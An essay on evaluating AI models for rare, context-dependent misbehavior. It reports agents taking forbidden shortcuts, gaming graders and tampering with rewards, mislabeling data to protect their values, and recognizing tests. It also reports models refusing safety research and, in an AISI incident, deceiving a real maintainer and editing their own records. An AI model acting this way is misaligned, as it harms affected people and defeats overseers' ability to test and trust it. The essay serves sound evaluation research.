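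OpenAI paused access to the model and built new evaluations from the incidents. OpenAI reports that the model behaved more safely in real use as it improved on these evaluations. The company also trained the model to remember instructions over long runs and added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory. After its own break-ins, Anthropic similarly added a misconfigured hacking exercise to its pre-release tests, with no solution inside the permitted targets.

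Building a test from an incident avoids the part of the search that takes the most work, which is finding a trigger. But the test then covers only triggers that have already caused trouble. Mowshowitz argues that a developer who keeps patching individual incidents may leave the underlying tendency in place. OpenAI's finding about real use is some evidence against this, but OpenAI gives no figures, and the new monitor was running at the same time.

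Reproducing an incident is also less reliable than resending a prompt. OpenAI replayed a small set of environments in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. But OpenAI notes that the model doesn't always misbehave again in a replay, partly because its replies are random and partly because the rebuilt environment isn't exact. A replay without misbehavior could therefore mean that a fix worked or that the misbehavior happened not to recur. A tester could tell which by first replaying the incident several times without the fix and counting how often the misbehavior returns.

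### When the honest route is closed

Long runs give an agent more opportunities to misbehave, but it also needs some reason to take them. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) studied which reasons matter. They built seven office-like tasks for command-line agents, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, the agent has to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall. It can scale services down and request an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval.

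Each task comes in eight versions. The researchers ran ten models three times on every version of every task, for 1,680 runs in all. A program checked the final state of the environment to see whether the agent had taken the shortcut, so the researchers didn't need a judge to interpret most runs. The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%.

| Version of the task | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|
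| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| Same, but someone is watching | 6 |
| Same, but the rule is vague | 14 |
| Same, but success is critical | 4 |
| Same, but success is critical and the framing existential | 3 |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

The paper gives the first and last counts directly, and the others can be calculated from the differences and the total it reports. Eighteen of the 86 cases come from versions that allowed the shortcut, so they weren't misbehavior. Excluding those versions, the rate is 5.4%.

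Telling the agents that success was critical made no difference, while blocking the official route raised the rate of shortcuts from 1.9% to 17.6%. The comparison of stakes had only four cases on each side, so it could have missed a modest effect, but not one as large as the effect of blocking the route. A tester would need 156 baseline runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one shortcut, but only 16 with the route blocked. To put pressure on the coding agent, a tester should therefore probably give it a test it can't fix, rather than a message about how much depends on the release.

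As in *Propensity Inference*, oversight had little effect. Agents took slightly more shortcuts when someone was watching, but the difference is too small to mean much.

The researchers examined the positive cases more closely and confirmed that in 83 of them the agent took a shortcut to complete the task. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the official route first. In one budget task, safe measures left the agents 500 credits short. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Both agents would have appeared well-behaved if the test had ended at the first obstacle.

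The behavior was also unevenly spread across models. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. In a small follow-up on the three tasks with the most shortcuts, the Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs with the official route blocked. A reminder of the policy cut this to 4 of 18. A tester who adds such a reminder to be fair to the agent could therefore hide most of the misbehavior she is testing for.

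These tasks were short, with no live users or long-running memory. They show that a tester can create a strong incentive without a ten-hour task, but not how the same incentive affects an agent in its ninth hour of work.

### When the model expects a grade

The coding agent's reward depends on passing every test. OpenAI's alignment researchers call a model reward-seeking if it forms an idea of what its grader rewards and acts on that idea. The grader could be a reward model in training, a scorer in an evaluation, or a monitor in real use.

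In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (August 2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues tried to produce such a model on purpose. They used large-scale reinforcement learning to train a model the size of Anthropic's Opus on 80 real training environments that they knew it could cheat. They call the resulting model Hacker-Opus, and consider it a plausible stand-in for what a training run would produce if nobody had worked hard to prevent cheating.

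In simulations of recent security incidents, Hacker-Opus attacked outside companies' systems to get answer keys, even after describing those systems as real. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, and it gave advice on biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. The original model, before this training, never made an unauthorized attack, which suggests that the training caused the attacks.

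But Hacker-Opus appeared aligned in evaluations without a clear grader or a rewarded way to misbehave. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research, and they say that its misalignment is very hard to detect with ordinary alignment evaluations. So a tester could run thousands of realistic conversations with Hacker-Opus and conclude that it was safe, because none of them offered a reward for misbehaving.

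Qi and colleagues created this model deliberately, so it isn't evidence of how common such models are. It does show that misconduct can depend on a feature that testers often leave out. A tester who suspects this feature matters can add it with little effort, for example by placing a visible scoring program in the environment.

The tester also has to consider what the model expects the grader to reward. In a test of ethics, a reward-seeker would presumably guess that ethical answers score well and give them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) avoids this problem by giving a model opposing beliefs about what the grader prefers and measuring how far its behavior moves. Two models trained to cheat moved further toward the grader's supposed preference than their original versions did, including on short programming tasks. The method requires access to training, but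 the tester doesn't have to catch the model doing anything seriously wrong.

### Four simulated workplaces

The case studies by Lynch and colleagues cover a wider range of motives. In three of them, an AI auditor simulated a workplace and played the people in it, with 20 runs per model. GPT-5.5 judged each transcript. The remaining study, on mislabeling, used 90 single calls for each model and condition.

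| Scenario | What counted | Highest rate | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage of a training run | Changing it secretly | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11 of 20 | Kimi K2.6, 1 of 20; ten others, none |
| Fraud by a startup founder | Altering records that could be evidence | DeepSeek V4, 20 of 20 | GPT-5.5, 13 of 20; Claude Sonnet 4.6, none |
| Labels for training data | Giving the wrong label | Claude Mythos Preview, 85.6% of calls | GPT-5.5, 11.1%; Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.1% |
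| Misreported safety result | Sending confidential information outside | Claude Opus 4.7, 3 of 20 | Six models, 1 of 20; six others, none |

The fraud scenario is the closest to a jailbreak because the founder asks for changes to the records. Several models made them in nearly every run. Secret sabotage and leaking, which nobody requested, were much rarer. This fits the idea that unrequested misconduct is harder to elicit, though the scenarios differ in too many other ways for a fair comparison.

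The mislabeling study is a clear exception. The model read a transcript in which another model refused an order on ethical grounds, such as one to help with mass surveillance. It then had to label whether that model had followed its instructions, and the correct label was always "no". When the prompt said a "no" label would be used to train future models not to refuse, Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls. When the prompt said a "yes" label would be used to discourage the behavior it described, the rate fell to 16.7%. For Claude Opus 4.8, it fell from 74.4% to 3.3%.

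A tester could elicit a wrong label with a single short call, without asking for one, by naming a consequence for values the model tends to defend. The effect also appeared in longer tasks. When Claude Opus 4.6 ran a whole audit and then labeled the result, it gave the wrong label in all 10 runs with the original consequence and in none when the consequence was reversed. The researchers had chosen transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend, so the low rates of wrong labels from other companies' models don't show that those models are more honest judges.

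In the leaking scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero in the 20 counted runs, but that count excludes the most interesting conduct. Opus 4.5 had learned that its company was about to overstate a safety result. Managers told it to drop the matter, and its attempt to email outside auditors failed. It then gave a nervous junior researcher the evidence, told her how outsiders were being misled, and helped her word a question about the result, which she posted in a channel shared with other labs. The people in the simulation had instructions never to suggest a leak. Lynch and colleagues have no reliable automated judge for this kind of coaching, because each message is reasonable on its own.

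Even if the scenarios were realistic, the rates would be weak evidence of how often models do these things in real use. The researchers revised the scenarios against particular models until something interesting happened, so a low rate may only mean that nobody had found a version that elicits the behavior from that model. Twenty runs is also a small sample. Even if none of them shows the behavior, a tester can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 14%.

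### Where to start a run

The coding agent's tester can run whole jobs, start near the end of a recorded job, or write a short task that makes the incentive explicit. Suppose again that the agent hides a failing test in 30% of the runs that contain its trigger. She then needs nine such runs.

| Kind of test | Agent time for nine runs | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Whole ten-hour jobs | 90 hours | Behavior too rare for nine runs |
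| The last hour of one recorded job | 18 hours, including the recording | Behavior that depends on a different history |
| A 15-minute task with a stated incentive | 2 hours 15 minutes | Forgotten rules, late obstacles, incentives nobody thought of |

It makes sense to start with short tasks, since an evaluator can try dozens of incentives in the time one full job takes. The mislabeling study shows how well this can work. But stating an incentive can also hint that the misbehavior is allowed. If the task description says that only the test score matters, an agent may disable a test as a way of following instructions. *Instrumental Choices* handles this by putting most of the pressure in the environment, for instance in a tool that doesn't work, rather than in the prompt.

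Starting a test from a record of earlier activity keeps more of the history. Some developers already do this with prefilling, in which the tester writes part of the model's side of the record. In a misalignment-continuation test, the record shows the model already doing something seriously wrong, and the tester checks whether the model continues.

The weakness of prefilling is that the model may notice that it didn't write the earlier messages. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models after such tests whether those messages were their own. Claude Opus 4.5 said that 88% of the prefilled records were not. The researchers had no comparable records of serious misconduct that the model had really produced, so they couldn't check whether it would disown those too.

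Tests with harmless preferences gave cleaner results. These tests used questions that a model answered consistently, such as whether it prefers indie games or blockbusters, and inserted text arguing for the other side. Opus 4.5 identified the insertion in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where it was, and never disowned its own text. Models also often drifted back to their usual preference without reporting anything wrong. If the same happens in a misalignment test, the model will look better behaved than it is, and the transcript may contain nothing to warn the tester.

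In some coding records, Opus 4.5 cited a trivial clue, hidden formatting tags that the testing software had left in the messages, as a reason to think the messages weren't its own. Asking a model whether it wrote the messages isn't a dependable check, since Claude Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful coding runs.

The coding agent's tester can avoid much of this problem. She wants to know whether the agent will start to misbehave, so she doesn't need a record of earlier misconduct. She can let the agent work honestly for nine hours, save its messages and the state of the machine, and run the last hour nine times from that point. Each run then continues from the agent's own messages, as long as the software restores them exactly. She has to save the job before the agent decides what to do about the failing test.

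But nine endings of one job share the same history, so they are weaker evidence than nine separate jobs. Suppose the agent's 30% rate means that three histories in ten lead it to hide the test every time and the other seven never do. If she restarts from a single history, she has a 70% chance of seeing nothing, however often she repeats the ending. With nine separate histories, that chance drops to 4%, but she has to make nine recordings and saves almost no time over running whole jobs. Starting from a recording is therefore best for studying a history she already knows is dangerous, such as one from an incident.

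Running whole jobs is still the only way to find a trigger that depends on something nobody thought to include in a shorter test. These runs may cost less than the table suggests, because developers already run long tasks to measure what their models can do. OpenAI's model made its public post during one of these runs, so the environment and the agent's time were already paid for, and the safety test added only the work of reading the trajectory.

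## Building tests the model takes for real use

Evaluation awareness can hide the coding agent's misbehavior even when the test includes the right trigger. If the agent suspects that someone will read the trajectory, a tester could run the job a hundred times without seeing the misbehavior.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters much less when the tester is trying to get a forbidden recipe. Suspicion might make a chat model refuse more often, so the tester might need more attempts. But a criminal can send the same prompt, and any wording that looked like a test will still look like one.

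### Recognizing a test, saying so and acting on it

Evaluators need separate measurements of whether a model recognizes a test, whether it mentions the test, and whether it changes its behavior, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it or mention it and still behave the same way.

To measure whether a model can tell tests from real use, testers can show it a transcript and ask which one it came from, or show it one of each and ask which is which. To find out whether the model brings up being tested without being asked, they have another model search its reasoning for such remarks. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used both methods on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They also counted "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how someone oversees or grades the model.

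| What the researchers counted | Tests | Real ChatGPT conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh copy of GPT-5.2, when asked, calls the transcript a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| The reasoning states that this is an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% | 0.018% |
| The reasoning includes metagaming | 61.9% to 76.0% | 0.12% |

The first row covers six kinds of standard test, including coding and mathematics benchmarks, while the other two rows cover only alignment tests. The fresh copy relied largely on obvious clues to identify tests, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly came from users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

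At these rates, a model that misbehaved only when it believed a situation was real would be willing to misbehave in about 95% of real conversations but in at most 1.1% of tests. The tests would therefore underestimate the problem by a factor of at least 86. Real models are probably much less consistent, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is in one.

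The gap between the first two rows also means that a model's silence is weak evidence that it noticed nothing, so a tester can't fix her results by discarding every run in which the model mentions being tested. Suppose the coding agent hides a failing test in 30% of the runs it takes for real and in none of the others. In 100 runs, it suspects it is being tested in 90 but says so in only 45. The tester sees it hide a failing test three times, all in the ten runs it took for real. Discarding the 45 runs raises her estimate from 3% to 5.5%, still far below 30%.

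To find out whether a model behaves differently because it suspects a test, testers have to change that belief and keep everything else the same. Hobbhahn (2025) writes in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that removing a model's awareness of being tested increases covert harmful behavior, and adding awareness reduces it. Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, the covert pursuit of aims their developers didn't intend.

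Newer models may react more strongly to signs of a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task on which Anthropic's models often cheated and added one line at the start, saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark that measures agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated very little in most of the other honeypots, which are environments with a deliberate opportunity to cheat, but it exploited flaws in an ordinary benchmark task that nobody had designed as a trap. The experiments took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

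A fix can also look better than it is if the model recognizes tests. In 2025 OpenAI trained its o3 model to reason about a set of rules against scheming before it acted, and covert actions fell from 13% of test runs to 0.4%. OpenAI warned that the model might have become better at recognizing tests, which could account for some of the improvement.

### When a test makes a model look worse

Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use, the opposite of what the examples above suggest. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six OpenAI models responded to warnings and restrictions during long tasks in a safety test and in comparable situations from real use. All six did worse in the test.

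Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Their behavior depended on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that they should respect warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that they should resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. A model that expects such an attack would presumably treat a genuine warning as part of it.

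These figures alone don't prove that the guesses caused the behavior, so Hsu and Arnesen also told models what to believe. Telling them only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference. Naming the correct objective raised the success rate substantially, and naming a wrong one lowered it. This could also explain peralice's result, since that line identified behavior as what was being measured.

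The comparison is limited because the researchers could only roughly match test situations to real ones. But it means a tester can't correct for suspicion by assuming the true rate of misbehavior is higher than she measured. If the coding agent thought a note saying "do not skip tests" was planted, it might ignore the note in her test but obey it in real use.

### Replaying real conversations

One way to make a test look like real use is to build it from real use, as OpenAI does in a method it calls Deployment Simulation. Williams and colleagues describe the method in five steps, where *Y* is the model people already use and *X* is the candidate to replace it.

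1. They sample user messages at random from recent conversations with *Y*. They keep the conversation up to each message and delete everything after it.
2. They have *X* write the next response.
3. An automated audit searches these responses for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has seen before.
4. They write a fixed grading prompt for each known category *c* of misbehavior and measure its rate, *r<sub>c</sub>*(*X* → *Y*). This is their forecast of *r<sub>c</sub>*(*X*), the rate in real use.
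5. If the company releases *X*, they apply the same graders to its real conversations and check the forecast.

Simulated conversations lack most of the clues that give away ordinary tests, because a real person wrote every user message. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 judged 5.1% of the simulated conversations to be tests, compared with 5.4% of the real ones.

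The researchers analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 categories, including hateful content and lying to the user about tools. They registered these forecasts before the release, improved the simulation afterward, and registered new forecasts on April 20, 2026. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The studies of earlier releases were retrospective.

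The baseline was Challenging Prompts, a set of real conversations that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%). Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concern extremism, where every model scored zero on the prompts, so the prompts predicted no change.

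Simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model was, on average, about as accurate for GPT-5.4 as running the simulation. But the simulation came closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. Developers most need to know about these large changes, though they can't tell in advance which categories will have them.

The researchers measure the error of a forecast as a factor, so that predicting double the true rate counts the same as predicting half:

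$$\text{error} = \max\left(\frac{r_{\text{forecast}}}{r_{\text{real}}}, \frac{r_{\text{real}}}{r_{\text{forecast}}}\right)$$

OpenAI reports that the forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

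To find the cause of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so any difference from real use had to come from the simulation rather than from a change in what users asked. They found that the simulated environment caused most of the large errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5.

Even so, the audit in step 3 is promising for context-dependent misbehavior because it doesn't require anyone to guess the trigger. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that an audit of a simulated release would have caught it beforehand. However, calculator hacking was fairly common, and it is the only new kind of misalignment they know of in the traffic they studied.

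### What past traffic leaves out

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Finding a new kind of misbehavior takes more than one case. For GPT-5.4, the researchers audited about 700,000 sampled responses and assumed they would notice anything that appeared at least ten times. If the coding agent hides a test in one of every 66,667 jobs, as before, a sample of 700,000 jobs would contain 10.5 cases on average, so the chance of getting at least ten would be only a little better than even. At ten hours per job, the sample would also take about 800 years of agent time.

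Long agent runs are also difficult to test because the method regenerates one response, which for an agent can include hundreds of tool calls that read and change files. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm the test is supposed to predict, so another model has to simulate the tool results.

Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI staff. They gave the simulating model the original run, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. Commands that didn't need the outside world could run on the copied code. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then saw a real and a simulated ending and tried to pick the real one. The judge chose wrong 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of the extra help, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it. That is about as good as possible,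 since a judge that was only guessing would be wrong half the time.

This is encouraging for the coding agent's tester, but the original run is less helpful once the new model departs from it. If the agent spends nine hours repairing the software in its own way, the simulating model has to invent more and more of what happens outside the copied code and keep it consistent.

Old logs also can't contain situations that don't exist yet. If a new model can work alone for days, users will give it jobs they never gave its predecessor. The conversations in the forecasting study exclude file attachments, business accounts and OpenAI's coding tool, so an incentive found mainly in those settings would be missing.

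In a December 2026 statement that Infobae summarizes, OpenAI said that its models become better at detecting tests with each generation. They notice inconsistent tool results, synthetic data and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a reaction. An environment that one generation takes for real may therefore look artificial to the next, even when it replays a real conversation. A tester who reuses an environment has to measure again how often each new model recognizes it as a test.

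### Tests of research sabotage

Replay can't test situations missing from the logs, so testers still have to invent some. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wanted to know whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested Opus 4.5 Preview (a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5), Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

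The team began with Petri, an open-source tool in which one model, the evaluator, tests another by playing its users and making up its tool results. Petri's environments often looked fake, with suspiciously convenient tools, so the team studied the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, sends to Anthropic's servers and imitated its tools and instructions.

Each scenario specified the purpose of the research, the task of the model being tested, whether the research would change that model, and whether the model worked alone or with a user. In some scenarios, the purpose was to make a model less inclined to preserve itself, and the model being tested had to write the training data. It could sabotage the project by quietly writing bad data.

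The team found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. An automated judge flagged a few runs, but people who read a selection of them found only false alarms. Opus 4.5 Preview and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to take part, sometimes because they thought the research would wrongly make a model less autonomous. A refusal is open and far less worrying than sabotage, but the tester learns little about what the model would have done if it had accepted the job.

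Souly and colleagues checked how realistic their test environment was by running ordinary coding tasks from their own office in it and asking three models to tell the resulting transcripts from real ones. The best model, Opus 4.5 Preview, was right 62% of the time, and the other two did worse than chance. But the models easily picked out the sabotage scenarios, often because the work in them was so sensitive.

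A model's suspicion that it is being tested may matter less than it seems. If real safety research also makes the model suspect a test, then the test reproduces how the model behaves at work. The researchers make this argument themselves, but it holds only if the model encounters such tasks about as often in real use as in the tests.

Opus 4.5 Preview said it might be in a test in 17.1% of cases when it could reason first, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3%. The evaluator could rewind a conversation and try another approach when the model refused or became suspicious. The final conversations contained fewer such remarks, but the researchers acknowledge that rewinding may sometimes select for conversations in which the model suspects a test but doesn't mention it.

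They also concede that a model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident that no one will catch it, or under some trigger they didn't try. The coding agent would pass a test like this if every scenario seemed to include a reviewer.

### Ten runs on the open internet

A test in July 2026 had the opposite result, although AISI was using it to measure hacking skill, not to look for misconduct. AISI gave agents a challenge on a simulated network, switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and left the agents connected to the real internet so that they could download tools.

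AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. One agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

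| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

At a rate of 21%, 13 independent runs would give a tester a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. So serious misconduct that nobody requested can be easy to elicit once the environment permits it. However, the runs that produced the 21% rate weren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The rate may therefore overstate how often a single agent would have started the misconduct on its own.

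These results show how much a test can miss when its environment makes the misconduct impossible. If AISI had cut off the internet, the same agents would have had no real maintainer to deceive, and the challenge would have measured only their hacking skill. The results don't contradict the sabotage tests, which used different models and a different kind of task.

AISI calls the evidence mixed on whether the agents thought they were acting in the real world. In the four break-ins described earlier, the instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that AISI, by contrast, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's assessment of its own four incidents doesn't cover the AISI runs, which the company said it would assess separately. Suspecting a test makes an agent's behavior worse if it leads the agent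 to attack real people it believes are fictional.

### The charge of contrivance

Critics of these tests argue that the scenarios are contrived, and that without a control nobody can tell what caused the behavior. If a tester tells a model to win no matter what, removes every honest option and then reports that it cheated, she may have learned only that models follow the scenario they are given.

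Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute thinks that talk of AI "going rogue" obscures the human decisions that made the AISI incident possible. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says, as quoted in Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*.

AISI's account partly supports her. Some of the prompts contained an error that led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, and its instructions didn't specifically forbid social engineering (manipulating people to get access). But in other runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended and still went outside the challenge. AISI had asked it to break into a simulated network, which is quite different from deceiving a volunteer who maintains real software.

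Hobbhahn, whom Stokel-Walker also interviewed, puts more weight on the pattern. Agents from several developers have chosen unauthorized routes when those seemed useful, even though the developers have a financial incentive worth billions of dollars to prevent it. He says the science is too immature to tell whether such behavior is inevitable.

The demand for controls seems right, and testers can meet it. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran each of their office tasks both with the honest route open and with it blocked, and the difference in results showed that blocking it mattered. Souly and colleagues removed the threat that the research would change the model, which overall made no difference to how often models refused. Without that control, a reader could easily have concluded that the models were protecting themselves. A similar control would help with Mitchell's objection. AISI could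 repeat the challenge with a working solution and an explicit ban on contacting outsiders.

Controls don't make a scenario more likely to occur, so we still can't treat the rate of misbehavior in a contrived test as the rate in real use. The result is still worth considering, because a scenario with open internet access and an unsolvable task would also have sounded contrived before AISI combined the two by accident.

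### Pressure against realism

A tester who wants to see rare misbehavior adds pressure, and pressure is one of the things that make a situation look like a test. Let *r* be the rate at which the coding agent hides a failing test when it takes the job for real, and *s* the chance that it suspects a test. If it never misbehaves when suspicious, the tester sees the behavior at a rate of

$$r(1-s)$$

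Suppose an ordinary job has *r* = 5% and *s* = 10%, so she sees a hidden test in 4.5% of runs. She then adds an impossible deadline, a threat to shut the agent down and a note that nobody will ever look at the code. These changes raise *r* to 30% and *s* to 90%, so the observed rate falls to 3%. From these results alone, she would conclude that pressure makes the agent slightly more honest.

An automated tester can put more pressure on a model than the researchers intended. Souly and colleagues told their evaluator model that its ultimate goal was to find misalignment. When they gave it a harmless project to improve a model's mathematics, it sometimes changed the project to training a model to solve students' homework instead of teaching them, and the models under test sometimes refused. After the researchers removed the instruction, refusals became less common for Sonnet 4.5 but slightly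 more common for Opus 4.5 Preview.

It probably helps to use pressure that real jobs already contain. Williams and colleagues observe that unexpected tool failures often lead to misalignment, and such failures are common in ordinary logs. The coding agent's tester could take a real repair job in which a test kept failing after every fix, remove the scheduled review and change nothing else. She should also run the original job and measure how often the agent recognizes each version as an evaluation. If removing the review increases both misbehavior and suspicion of being evaluated, she at least knows that suspicion didn't produce the good behavior in the original.

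Tests are most realistic in the real world, but there they can hurt people. AISI is now building finer controls on internet access into its hacking challenges and hopes to keep them realistic. However, an agent could notice each blocked connection and take it as another clue that it is being tested.

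## What can be concluded when testing finds nothing

Suppose the tester runs 300 repair jobs and finds no case of the coding agent hiding a failing test. The agent may be honest, but she would get the same result if none of the jobs contained the trigger for this behavior, if 300 runs were too few, if the judge overlooked a hidden test, or if the agent recognized the jobs as tests.

### Telling the explanations apart

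| Possible reason for finding nothing | A check that could reveal it |
|---|---|
| No job contained the trigger | Count the runs in which each suspected condition occurred, and vary the conditions that never changed |
| There were too few runs | Work out the highest rate the runs leave open, about 3/*n* |
| The judge missed a case | Mix in trajectories known to contain hidden tests and see how many the judge flags |
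| The agent recognized the test | Change what the agent believes about the job and keep everything else the same |
| The agent doesn't hide tests | None directly, but this becomes more likely as she rules out the other reasons |

Counting how often the conditions for misbehavior arose can quickly establish whether a clean result is informative. If the agent fixed every failing test in all 300 jobs, it never had a failure to hide, so the runs provide no evidence about its honesty.

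A single good run may also be luck. In one of the Claude break-ins, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it identified its target as real. When Anthropic reran it from different points in the transcript, the model kept attacking in most of the reruns.

Judges can accept an agent's excuses. After the break-ins, Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. These monitors would have missed the incident that worried the company most, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library of Python code. The monitor accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. The coding agent's judge could make the same mistake if the agent wrongly wrote that a failing test was obsolete. The tester should therefore check the judge on known cases of misbehavior with plausible excuses, as well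 as on blatant cases.

A model's statements about its situation are also weak evidence of what it believes. Anthropic first described the break-ins as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept referring to the real internet as a simulation. It later decided that this claim was too strong. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model's actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The coding agent's tester could make similar edits, removing signs of a test and checking whether hidden tests appear. If none do, suspicion of a test becomes a less likely explanation, unless the agent still suspected one and didn't mention it.

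She can also check the whole procedure. A colleague trains a copy of the agent to hide tests when a certain trigger is present, and she tries to find the trigger without being told what it is. Researchers call a model with a deliberate flaw like this a model organism. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* traces the name to the fruit flies used in biology laboratories. If she misses the planted trigger, her 300 clean runs mean little. If she finds it, her method works on at least one trigger, though a natural one may be harder to find.

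### How much an empty result should count

Let π be the probability, before any testing, that the agent hides tests under some trigger. Let σ be the test's sensitivity, the chance that it finds at least one case if the agent does hide tests. If the judge raises no false alarms, Bayes' rule gives the probability after an empty result:

$$\Pr(\text{hides tests} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{\pi(1-\sigma)}{1-\pi\sigma}$$

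Suppose π is 20%. The tester thinks there is a 50% chance that her jobs include the trigger and, if they do, a 40% chance that the agent takes them for real. If both hold, she has a 95% chance of seeing a case that the judge recognizes. The sensitivity is then

$$\sigma = 0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.95 = 0.19$$

Her 300 clean runs lower the probability from 20% to 16.8%. Ten times as many runs would lower it only to 16.7%, because extra runs raise the 95% but not the other two numbers. If she knew the trigger and were certain that the agent took the jobs for real, the same 300 clean runs would lower the probability to 1.2%.

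These inputs are guesses, and another tester might reasonably choose quite different ones. But the calculation shows that she should now spend her budget on new situations and more realistic jobs.

### When a jailbreak campaign fails

A failed search for forbidden text is easier to interpret than a failed search for rare, context-dependent misbehavior. Suppose a jailbreaker uses one automated method to generate 10,000 prompts, and the model refuses them all. She can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 10,000 prompts generated this way would succeed.

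When a search for jailbreaks finds nothing, the result puts a limit on what a stated attack can achieve with a stated amount of effort. That limit is useful because a criminal also has to search and pay for his attempts. It doesn't prove the model is safe, since someone may invent a better method. Most other explanations for finding nothing are also less of a problem here than with rare misbehavior. The attack itself is the trigger, so every run contains it. If the model refuses because a prompt looks like a test, it will presumably refuse the same prompt from a criminal. The jailbreaker can also check her method on an older model she knows it can jailbreak.

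In ordinary use, users can create the situations that trigger the coding agent's misbehavior without meaning to. A company that gives the agent 10,000 jobs a day gets through 300 of them in under 45 minutes. The effort a tester spends looking for the trigger therefore doesn't indicate how much effort users would need to set it off.

### How Anthropic argues from finding nothing

When testing finds nothing, a developer still has to decide whether to use the model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out one argument about misalignment in high-stakes settings. It separates pervasive misalignment, which appears across a wide range of inputs, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only on specific ones. Earlier reports called the pervasive kind coherent, meaning that a model consistently pursues dangerous goals. A model with the context-dependent kind takes on such goals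 in narrow circumstances, and elsewhere neither pursues nor hides them.

Anthropic calls unknown severe pervasive misalignment "very unlikely". For unknown context-dependent misalignment, it claims instead that the expected harm is low. Its reasons are weaker versions of those it gives for pervasive misalignment, such as experience with earlier models and the results of its alignment assessment. It adds that a model would have to get many things right to turn a narrow failure into a catastrophe, which current models probably can't do.

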